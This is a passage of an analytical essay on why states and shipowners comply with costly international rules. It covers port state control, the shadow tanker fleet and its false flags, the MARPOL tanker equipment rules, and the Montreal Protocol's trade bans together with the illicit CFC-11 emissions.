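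The large open registers now appear to perform well. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the chamber's 2025–26 table gives the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) no more than one negative mark each. Shipowners have an interest in defending the flags they use, and ratifying a treaty is easier than enforcing it, but the inspection results come from governments.

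Some statistical evidence suggests that inspections improve ships. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63 per cent. Part of that drop could be owners fixing the faults inspectors had recorded, which is still an improvement. But the study followed ships that came back for another inspection, so it could miss those that went elsewhere.

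The main objection to port state control is that owners can move their ships elsewhere. In the tanker example, if ports in another region have only a 10 per cent chance of detaining the ship at each inspection, neglect costs the owner $120,000 a year there. Moving the unrepaired ship there saves him $380,000, so the move is worthwhile unless he earns at least that much less from its cargoes.

Detention rates differ widely by region. The United States detained ships in 0.85 per cent of its safety examinations in 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). In the Black Sea the rate was 9.07 per cent of ships inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Substandard ships may be avoiding American ports and gathering in the Black Sea, or inspectors may differ in which ships they choose and how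 strictly they judge them. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007), in *A global view on port state control*, analysed 183,819 inspections from several regions. They attributed differences in the chance of detention largely to the port states and how they treated faults, and less to the ships' age, flag or owner. Owners can therefore lower their risk of detention by choosing their ports, but most must go where the cargo is, and the data do not establish how many owners choose ports for this reason.

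IMO also audits the states themselves. The audits became compulsory in January 2016, and a ship can get the Paris agreement's low-risk rating only if its flag state has undergone one. IMO's summaries of the results describe recurring failures to put treaty amendments into national law, to send IMO the required reports and to supervise the classification societies. The first failure arises because an amendment to SOLAS takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object, so a country can be bound by a rule that its parliament has never enacted. A bad audit leads to a corrective plan, but it doesn't by itself keep any ship out of port.

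### Tankers that no longer need those ports

Western sanctions on Russian oil have created a large group of ships outside this system. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a price cap. Many old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance now carry such oil. One estimate in FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) puts this "shadow fleet", which also carries oil from other sanctioned countries, at about 1,000 ships, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tankers.

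Western governments pressed open registries to drop these ships, and many did. Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned Russian shadow vessels on their registers, and Panama has removed almost two thirds since May 2025, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a study by CREA, a research group that tracks Russian oil exports. The ships moved to smaller registers, including Comoros and Gambia. When Western governments pressed these registers too, some owners sailed under false flags, with forged papers or by claiming a country that had never registered the ship. The tanker Sun sailed under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025, then claimed a Cameroonian registration in 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026).

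By June 2026, Cameroon's register was among the three most used by the Russian shadow fleet. Under pressure from the European Union, Cameroon decided to remove several of the fleet's ships. Raoul Sumo Tayo, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies, thinks reforming registration would not be enough to stop the networks using the flag (allAfrica, *Can Cameroon Rescue Its Flag from 'Shadow Fleet'?*, 2026).

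European governments have also acted against the ships themselves, boarding and detaining about 13 tankers in European or British waters in the first half of 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). French troops boarded one in the Mediterranean in May, and Royal Marines took control of another, the Cameroon-flagged Smyrtos, in the English Channel in June.

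Whether false flags are becoming rarer depends on whose ships one counts:

| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Russian shadow vessels under false flags (CREA) | 101 in October 2025 | 45 in June 2026 |
| Ships at risk of using false flags (the data company Kpler) | 157 in November 2025 | 354 in October 2026 |
| Ships that IMO lists as falsely flagged | 529 in April 2026 | 587 in November 2026 |

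The Kpler figures come from FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) and the IMO figures from Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). The counts use different methods, and only CREA's is limited to the Russian trade. Still, false flags seem to have declined among the ships Europe was boarding while spreading elsewhere. Between August and November 2026, another data company, Windward, found 278 ships linked to Iran using fake identities.

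CREA credits the detentions with the decline, but ships could also switch to Russia's register at the time. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 did so, 87 per cent of them already under sanctions. More than half of the 107 had flown at least one false flag between being sanctioned and joining. Boardings probably made false flags too risky, but they did not take the ships out of the trade.

### Why exclusion has less effect on them

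Suppose an outside buyer in the ten-country example pays every defector a bonus of 3. Even with markets closed to defectors, a country then does better by complying only if more than six others comply, instead of more than three. If the bonus is above 6, a country does better by defecting even when all nine others comply. Buyers of sanctioned oil provide something like this bonus by giving tankers work that law-abiding competitors refuse.

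Exclusion also has less effect on an owner who has already lost access. If a tanker may not sell its services in Europe, its owner loses nothing from a ban on entering European ports. The tanker has also lost access to the main Western insurers, who would otherwise demand proper surveys and pay for a spill. Sanctions meant to cut Russia's income can therefore weaken the incentives that kept the same ships safe.

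The Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil to India, ran aground in Oman on 30 June 2026. By mid-August the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres. MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) reports that no recognized Western insurer covered the ship. The international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills refused to pay for the clean-up because it treated the incident as an act of war. An explosion had apparently damaged the ship off Yemen three weeks earlier, so poor maintenance may have played no part in the wreck. But the registered owner had dissolved, and the flag state had suspended its register for fraud, as FleetLeaks reports in its account of the shadow fleet. This left no obvious party to pay a bill of perhaps $200 million to $500 million.

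Coastal states can do little to a tanker that sails past without calling at a port. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids them to hamper its innocent passage through their waters or to impose design or equipment rules on it beyond the generally accepted international ones. On the high seas, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship only on a few grounds, such as reasonable suspicion that the ship has no nationality.

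European forces used this ground on 1 December 2026, when Spanish sailors boarded the empty tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. The finding may help authorities at the ship's destination to act. They could detain a dangerous ship under the ordinary safety rules without supporting the sanctions, but a country that wants the cheap oil has a reason not to inspect the ship carefully.

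Once a tanker has a genuine Russian registration, warships can no longer board it as a stateless ship, and Russia must survey and supervise it as any flag state would have to. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas aboard and drifted for more than a month. Russia mounted no salvage operation, according to CREA, and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship. Liberia or Panama would risk losing customers after such a case. Russia has less to fear, because it wants its fuel delivered more than it wants registration fees, and most of the ships that recently joined its register have few other flags to choose from.

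## Two costly standards that were obeyed: tanker equipment and ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1980s, almost all oil tanker owners obeyed a very expensive rule that required extra tanks and washing gear to keep oil out of the sea, while many captains went on breaking the limits on how much oil they could discharge. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and both gave people strong economic reasons to cheat. In *Regime design matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) therefore attributed the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

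### Discharge limits and ship equipment

An empty tanker floats too high to handle safely, so it takes on seawater as ballast. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes how, until the 1950s, crews pumped ballast water into some of the cargo tanks, washed out the others with more seawater and emptied the oily mixture overboard before they reached port. About 0.4 per cent of a cargo clings to the tanks, which came to 400 tons on an average voyage. The world's tankers put a million tons or more into the sea each year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents. Countries with large fleets were reluctant to regulate the practice, and those whose beaches were polluted had little power over foreign ships.

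MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, set three limits on discharges and also required tankers to carry certain equipment:

| Rule | Who could detect a breach | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the country that detected it |
| At most 60 litres per mile farther out | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the flag state |
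| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on each voyage in ballast | Inspectors at the port where the tanker next loaded oil | Courts of the loading country or the flag state |
| Equipment on board | Inspectors in any port, and surveyors during construction | Courts of the country that detected it, which could also detain the ship |

Under the limit of 1/15,000, a tanker that carries 100,000 tons may discharge less than 7 tons of oil, compared with the 400 tons it would otherwise discharge. Full compliance with the discharge limits would have ended nearly all routine oil pollution from tankers.

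But the limits were very hard to enforce. A pilot who saw a slick couldn't easily tell whether the ship was discharging 50 litres per mile or 80, and at night might see nothing. Inspectors at an oil terminal had an easier task, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly washed them out into the sea. But the terminals were in oil-exporting countries, which gained little by delaying the ships collecting their oil.

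Suppose dumping saves an owner $5,000 per voyage in time and port fees, and a court convicts one dumper in 500. A fine would then have to exceed $2.5 million to deter dumping, and few courts would impose that much for a few tons of oil.

A careful crew could save oil worth $17,000 per voyage, which in theory covered the cost of obeying the limits. But independent owners carried other people's oil, so much of this saving went to their customers. Oil companies liked the limit of 1/15,000 partly because it would make independent owners keep oil they would otherwise have dumped.

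Surveys from the 1970s found that even the oil companies' own tankers discharged on average about three times that limit, and independent tankers discharged far more. Governments had agreed on the limit in 1969, but it became binding only in 1978, so these surveys measure willingness to comply more than violations. Evidence for later years is mostly indirect, because people rarely witness discharges.

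The equipment rules covered segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of seawater, and the residue goes ashore with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

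The segregated tanks cost about $5 million per ship and $1,500 more per voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could give the same protection for less money. Yet by 1991, more than 90% of tankers had the equipment the treaty required for ships of their age.

### Why owners fitted the tanks

A captain can discharge oil at night without anyone's approval, but an owner who wanted a new tanker without segregated ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to approve it, a flag state to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Mitchell argued that the equipment rule worked partly because it prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could only deter them. The rule also cost governments little because it relied on existing surveys and inspections. Missing tanks are harder for a surveyor to overlook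 than thin steel, although surveyors still had a reason to be lenient because shipowners paid them.

Detention was also a more credible penalty than a fine. A port could detain a tanker until it no longer threatened the marine environment, which for a ship without the right tanks might mean months in a shipyard. The owner would lose the ship's earnings during that time and still have to pay for the tanks, so leaving them out saved money only if the ship could avoid every port that checked.

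Roginko (1994), reviewing the research in *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements*, notes that a rule prescribing a technology is easy to check but prevents companies from reaching the same result more cheaply. A rule that prescribes a result leaves them that freedom, but governments can enforce it only if they can measure the result. The share of ships with the required equipment also doesn't show how much less oil reached the sea. Segregated tanks keep ballast clean even if the captain opposes the treaty, but a crew can neglect the washing gear.

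### Oil prices and American pressure

Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979, which made the oil left in the tanks more valuable. This could explain why owners bought crude oil washing equipment, which recovers that oil. Higher prices are a poor explanation for segregated tanks, which gave owners no such return and which they kept fitting after prices collapsed in 1986.

American pressure is a more serious alternative to Mitchell's explanation. Shipping states accepted the equipment rules at a 1978 conference largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) describes how leadership had passed from Britain to the United States, which wanted cleaner seas far more and had far more power to get its way.

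The United States also required the equipment under its own law. *46 USC 3705*, a section of its shipping code, extended the requirement to smaller crude oil tankers once they were 15 years old. In 1981, the U.S. Coast Guard issued a circular setting out how its officers would board and inspect foreign as well as American tankers.

American pressure alone does not seem to explain why owners fitted the tanks. The United States wanted less oil in the sea by whatever means, so its pressure should have made captains obey the discharge limits better too. But it couldn't see what tankers discharged in mid-ocean. Compliance above 90 per cent must also include many tankers that seldom visited American ports, although their owners may have fitted the tanks to keep that option open or to make the ships easier to sell.

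American power and the design of the rule probably worked together, because American inspectors could act when a tank was missing. In another article, Mitchell (1994) likewise credits rules that used differences in what states wanted and could do. The tanker case therefore can't show that an equally visible rule would work without a strong country willing to detain ships that broke it.

### The phase-out of CFCs

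Inspectors can board a few thousand tankers, but they can't check every refrigerator and spray can in the world. Many of these once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Every country benefits when one country cuts its CFC use, so each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' cuts.

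The Montreal Protocol of 1987 avoids the problem of inspecting refrigerators by limiting what each country produces and consumes. It defines consumption with a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can calculate this from its customs records and the records of a few chemical companies. As with the tankers, the rule applies where there are only a few actors to monitor.

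The *1987 Montreal Protocol* originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century, and governments soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the phase-out to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide. Twenty-four countries took part at the start, and every UN member later ratified the treaty. Its current text also covers the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses.

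Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and wanted refrigerators. The Protocol gave them about ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments agreed to create a fund through which industrial countries would pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined only after that. According to the economist Scott Barrett in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), cooperation was still a problem, but the difficult part was now getting rich countries to pay for cuts elsewhere rather than to cut their own emissions.

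Some chemical companies had reasons to support the phase-out. Roginko cites research that found the substitutes more profitable than the old CFCs. The substitutes' producers organized in favour of the phase-out, while the customers who stood to lose were poorly organized. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* points out that binding limits also gave the companies certainty. A company has little reason to build a factory for an expensive substitute if the cheap chemical may stay on sale.

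### How the trade ban worked

The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, as adopted in 1987, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Developing-country members had to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993, and further steps would cover products that contained the chemicals.

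The market open to countries outside the treaty therefore shrank each time another country joined. Barrett argued that this made joining the treaty resemble a coordination game with a tipping point, even though protecting the ozone layer remained a prisoner's dilemma.

In the ten-country example, defecting from the costly rule saves a country 3. If there are *k* members and each one's trade ban costs an outsider an amount *p*, staying outside costs *k* × *p*. Joining pays when

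*k* × *p* > 3

If each ban causes a loss of 1, joining is worthwhile only when there are more than three members, as before. If the loss is 0.5, there must be more than six, and if it is 0.3, joining isn't worthwhile even when all nine others are members.

Without trade bans, the treaty in that example stopped at three members. If each member's ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 1, five members are enough to draw in the rest. At that point members and outsiders each get 5, but an outsider that joined would get 7. Once all ten countries are members, each gets 15, and a country that left would get only 9.

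In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) found that trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty also had a minimum participation clause, which delays its obligations until enough countries have joined. In Barrett's model, every country then joins and none restricts trade. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, and took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

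Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this kind of arrangement in a laboratory. Players could vote to make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Groups tried this link more often when a single vote could impose it on everyone than when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, but they coordinated less reliably and did worse overall.

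Some evidence also comes from the Protocol itself. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade clause.

Members could use the same threat against a country that had already joined. In the 1990s, Russia warned that it would miss its deadline for giving up CFCs. According to Barrett, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Russia complied. Foreign donors also paid to help close Russia's CFC factories, so the threat may not have been the only reason.

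### When a trade ban is credible

The calculation so far lets members close their markets at no cost to themselves. Suppose instead that a ban costs each member an amount *c* for every outsider it shuts out. A country that joins *k* others faces 9 − *k* outsiders, so membership costs it an extra *c* × (9 − *k*). If each ban still costs an outsider 1, joining pays when *k* is greater than (3 + 9*c*) ÷ (1 + *c*):

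| Cost to a member of shutting out one outsider | Joining pays once this many others are members |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 3 |
| 0.2 | more than 4 |
| 0.5 | more than 5 |
| 1 | more than 6 |

The last row could represent retaliation, where each outsider closes its own market in return and does as much harm as it suffers. Barrett and Dannenberg found in their model that retaliation makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely to remain when trade is linked to a public good. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" with tariffs on non-members and assumed that outsiders would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg criticize this assumption because they think such a promise would not be credible.

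The table also assumes that members carry out the bans, although each could save *c* per outsider by quietly going on trading.

Barrett argued that trade leakage made the threat to restrict trade in CFCs credible. If members close their CFC factories but go on importing, production moves to outsiders. The members lose the business, and the ozone layer is little better protected. Suppose that a member loses 0.7 per outsider to leakage if its border is open, but 0.5 if it closes the border. Closing the border is then in the member's own interest, so outsiders have reason to believe that it will do so.

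A ban on CFCs was also narrow enough to administer. The Protocol threatened trade restrictions on goods made with CFCs, but members never needed to impose them. Barrett thought that climate policy would be much harder to enforce through trade, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases and customs officers can't work out how much each one released. He also suspected that the Protocol's trade clause broke world trade rules, although no country had complained.

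Other models are less favourable to sanctions. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much countries differ. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* describes how sanctions can backfire by making it cheaper for a country that cares about the environment to act alone, since other countries may then rely on it to do so.

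### Was the Protocol cheap?

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cited the Protocol as an agreement with little depth, which gave states little reason to cheat. The paper pointed out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. It quoted Barrett himself, who had written in 1994 that the Protocol might not have improved much on what countries would have done without cooperating, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought it might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium".

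The American figures support this objection. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly skin-cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. In terms of the ten-country example, the United States, the Protocol's most powerful backer, would have gained by complying whatever other countries did.

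The objection is weaker for other countries and later years. China and India expected to use far more CFCs as they grew richer, and they held out for money before joining. The complete phase-out also went well beyond the cuts of 1987. The Protocol was shallow for the country that pushed hardest for it and deeper for those that joined because of money and trade restrictions. Its success is therefore weak evidence on whether those tools would work if the leading countries also faced a large net loss.

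### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make foam, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old foam released the last of it. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or roughly a quarter. Changes in stratospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

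The researchers traced the source by comparing air samples. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which suggested new emissions in the north. From 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii rose and fell together with those of two other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Calculations of where the air had come from also pointed to eastern Asia.

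Old foam was unlikely to be the source of the higher emissions, because its rate of CFC-11 release would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions were falling in the United States, which had used a lot of the foam. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Rigby reports in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that other data soon supported the finding of higher emissions.

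EFCTC, a European industry group for fluorocarbon makers, replied that the extra emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. Its members had an interest in the Protocol's reputation, and the estimate assumed that emissions would not grow further.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A year later, scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan attributed around half or more of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about where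 they were before the rise.

No country restricted trade with China over the episode. The Protocol's import ban applied to countries outside the treaty, and China was a member whose companies had evaded its law. Scientists took about six years to notice the cheating and publish their findings, and their measurements could trace it to a region but not to a factory.

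## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The foam makers who used CFC-11 and the captains who emptied oily tanks at night relied on nobody noticing. By contrast, Russia jams satellite navigation where its neighbours can measure it, and governments announce their travel bans. In the table below, a breach counts as hurting the violator only if the harm comes directly from the breach, not from retaliation.

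| Duty | Who pays | Who benefits | Does a breach hurt the violator? | Can others see it? | Can they exclude the violator? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard radio phrases | Each state, mostly once | Everyone in the airspace | Yes | Yes, on the radio | Little need | 44% of surveyed pilots met other phrases at least once per flight |
| Agreed radio frequencies | Whoever has to move or wait | All users of the band | Usually | Yes | Only from the Register | Largely kept, but no score exists |
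| English for pilots and controllers | The state that trains them | Its own crews and foreign ones | Partly | Often only in an emergency | In law, but there were too many laggards | 54 of 190 states reported compliance in 2010 |
| Airline safety oversight | The government and its airlines | Passengers of all countries | Partly | Yes, through audits | Yes, by banning airlines | Average audit score of 69% in 2025 |
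| Accident investigation | The government, sometimes its airline | Operators everywhere | Little | Yes, through audits | Hardly | Average audit score of 56% in 2024 |
| No jamming of satellite navigation | A state that fears drones | Neighbours, aircraft and ships | Less than it helps | Yes, engineers can trace it | Hardly | Israel settled, Russia continues |
| Reporting outbreaks | The reporting state | Mostly other states | Only if exposed | Often late | They tend to exclude states that report | Unknown, because nobody counts hidden outbreaks |
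| Laboratories and surveillance | Each state | Its own people and other states | Partly | Poorly | No | 64 states said they had them by 2014 |
| No needless travel bans | The government that keeps its border open | States that report | No | Yes | Not in practice | 15 countries had restrictions by 28 May 2026 |
| Supervision of ships by the flag state | The register, in lost fees | Crews and coasts | Little | Yes, in port | Yes, unless the ship avoids strict ports | 4.18% of Paris MoU inspections led to detention in 2025 |
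| Limits on oil discharges | The tanker owner | Coasts | No | Rarely | Rarely | Oil companies' tankers averaged three times the limit in the 1970s |
| Tanker equipment | The tanker owner | Coasts | No | Yes, in any port | Yes, by detention | Over 90% of tankers by 1991 |
| CFC phase-out | Producers and users | Everyone | Little | Mostly | Yes, through trade | Near zero reported production, then illegal CFC-11 |

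### Incentives

Standard phrases and agreed frequencies need little enforcement between states, because a state that ignores them endangers its own aircraft or loses listeners. A state or shipowner could save something by breaking any of the other rules. The prisoner's dilemma alone can't fully explain how well those rules were followed, because shipowners fitted the required tanks and governments phased out CFCs despite that incentive.

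States tend to comply better with costly safety standards when others can exclude violators without much harm to themselves. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the required tanks, and members of the Montreal Protocol could stop trading with outsiders. No one has comparable leverage over a country that jams satellite signals, closes its border or hides an accident report. The English requirement came with a penalty, but using it would have done other states too much harm. In outbreak reporting, the penalty falls on the states that report.

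State incentives don't explain all of the records. Hardly anyone excludes a country for neglecting accident investigation, so a government that cared only about its own costs would score well below 56 per cent in that area. State incentives also don't explain the wording pilots hear on the radio, because individuals choose it.

It is easy to defend the incentive account against such cases by deciding afterwards that the state must have wanted to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubted that any calculation could show, without circular reasoning, whether a state had kept a treaty only when doing so served its interests. The account can be tested only where evidence of the costs comes from outside the compliance record. Such evidence exists for the price of the tanks and for Russia's reasons for jamming, but it is much weaker for accident investigation.

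### Capacity

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assumed that states generally try to keep their treaties. Officials, they argued, have little time to weigh the pros and cons of every duty again, so they follow the existing rule. The treaty probably suits their country reasonably well, because their own colleagues spent years negotiating it. Officials also feel bound by law, and one who proposes an open violation must work hard to justify it. The Chayeses cited Robert Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign relations, which identified only forty interesting cases where the United States had seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

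On this view, most breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. Treaty language can be ambiguous, like the height limits that controllers and pilots read in opposite ways. A government may lack the staff, money or knowledge to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Large changes also take time, so a count of breaches made soon after a treaty takes effect can be misleading. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, more openness, and technical and financial help rather than formal penalties.

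They also thought a treaty can survive substantial non-compliance. Drivers on American highways averaged perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the authorities seemed content with that.

The English requirement and the missing disease laboratories support the view that states sometimes fail to comply because they lack the capacity. With three qualified teachers, Nepal could not have met the English deadline whatever the penalty. But a lack of capacity can't explain breaches of a duty that only requires a state to refrain from something. Chayes and Chayes observed that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Similarly, Russia can switch off its jammers, and the United States and Canada can leave a border open.

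A government's capacity to enforce safety standards is also partly a choice. A poor government may be unable to match what airlines pay inspectors, but a richer one that pays them less has chosen to. Aviation audit scores have improved far more for staff qualifications than for resolving safety issues, which is roughly what one would expect if training helps governments learn how to inspect an airline but doesn't make them more willing to ground it.

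Persuasion is important in this theory. A government accused of a breach has to give reasons, and its partners can examine its excuses and rule them out one by one until it must either comply or openly defy the rule. Chayes and Chayes called this "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". Their example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 km from the nearest border, although the treaty on missile defences required such radars to be at the edge of the country. The Soviet Union first called it a space-tracking station but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

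The Radio Regulations Board rejected Russia's excuses in much the same way, but the jamming continued. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States had linked progress on future arms agreements to the radar, but the Board had nothing similar to offer Russia.

### Depth

Downs and colleagues accepted that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but disagreed that enforcement therefore matters little. They gave the example of a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may choose treaties that they can keep without enforcement.

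The ten-country example can show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Suppose that each country chooses how far to cut its pollution. A cut of *x* gives every country a benefit of 2*x* and costs the country that makes it 5*x*². Without a treaty each country would cut by 0.2, because that maximizes its own net gain of 2*x* − 5*x*². The depth of a treaty that requires a cut of *x* is therefore *x* − 0.2. If a country goes back to 0.2 while the others comply, it gains

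5 × (*x* − 0.2)²

Doubling the depth makes cheating four times as profitable. As before, each market that closes to a cheat costs it 1:

| Cut required | Depth | Each country's result if all comply | Gain from cheating | Closed markets needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 15 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 16.2 | 17 |

States would comply fully with the first treaty, but it would change nothing. The last treaty would be best for everyone, but there are only nine other markets to close.

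Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation sustained a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Their historical evidence comes from areas where rules became stricter. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. In fisheries, where enforcement was weak, rich countries were often the main violators, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation for the warships that Japan and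 Italy built in breach of the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, some of them 20 per cent heavier than announced.

Arms control also supplies a counterexample. Around the end of the Cold War, the START agreement cut nuclear warheads by 40 per cent with no enforcement provision. Downs and colleagues suspected that this treaty was shallower than it looked, because the Soviet system that had driven demand for the weapons was disappearing. That may be right, but it exposes a weakness in their argument. Because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, they can always reclassify a deep agreement that states kept as a shallow one.

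Depth helps explain why states do better at passing aviation laws than at acting on them, and why the United States was so willing to give up CFCs. It can't by itself explain the tanker rules. Owners saved far more by leaving out the tanks than by dumping oil, yet they complied better with the tank rule. Downs and colleagues attribute this to enforcement, since each day a ship was detained cost its owner about $20,000, well above the typical fine for a discharge. Their theory predicts good compliance with a deep rule if the penalty is large enough, so the compliance with the tank rule supports it.

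Chayes and Chayes answered the charge of shallowness by arguing that treaties can start with modest demands and grow. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required little more than cooperation in research, and the cuts in CFCs came later. Frischmann (2003), in *A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law*, makes the related point that states build institutions partly to adjust their commitments when science or costs change, which a theory limited to monitoring and punishment will miss. But the ozone rules grew stricter with a trade ban and a fund in place, so they don't show that a treaty can deepen through goodwill alone.

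A broader study by Hoffman and colleagues, summarized in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims. It also found that enforcement is the main feature negotiators could change to improve treaties. Trade and finance are also the areas where governments can most easily exclude one another.

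However, more enforcement can do harm. Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that outside coercion can displace the parties' own reasons for keeping an agreement. They draw on studies of contracts between individuals, and it is uncertain whether governments react the same way.

### Design

Negotiators can often pursue the same aim through either a rule whose violations others can see or one whose violations stay hidden. Mitchell's two tanker rules are the best evidence that this choice matters, and the Montreal Protocol's limits on production and trade also support this.

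Someone also has to check compliance. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that treaties organize this very differently, and that the international agency monitoring the nuclear non-proliferation treaty carries out inspections itself. The limits on oil discharges left much of the checking to oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to do it.

Being able to see violations does little to improve compliance if nobody can act on them, as with travel bans and Russia's jamming. In the tanker case, ports also had the legal power to detain ships and a reason to use it.

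A duty that is easy to check may also stop serving its purpose, as with lenient English tests. Chayes and Chayes warned that precise rules create loopholes. GATT prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steel companies to limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". The tank rule was harder to evade this way, since a ship either has separate ballast tanks or doesn't.

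### When a leading power sets the standard

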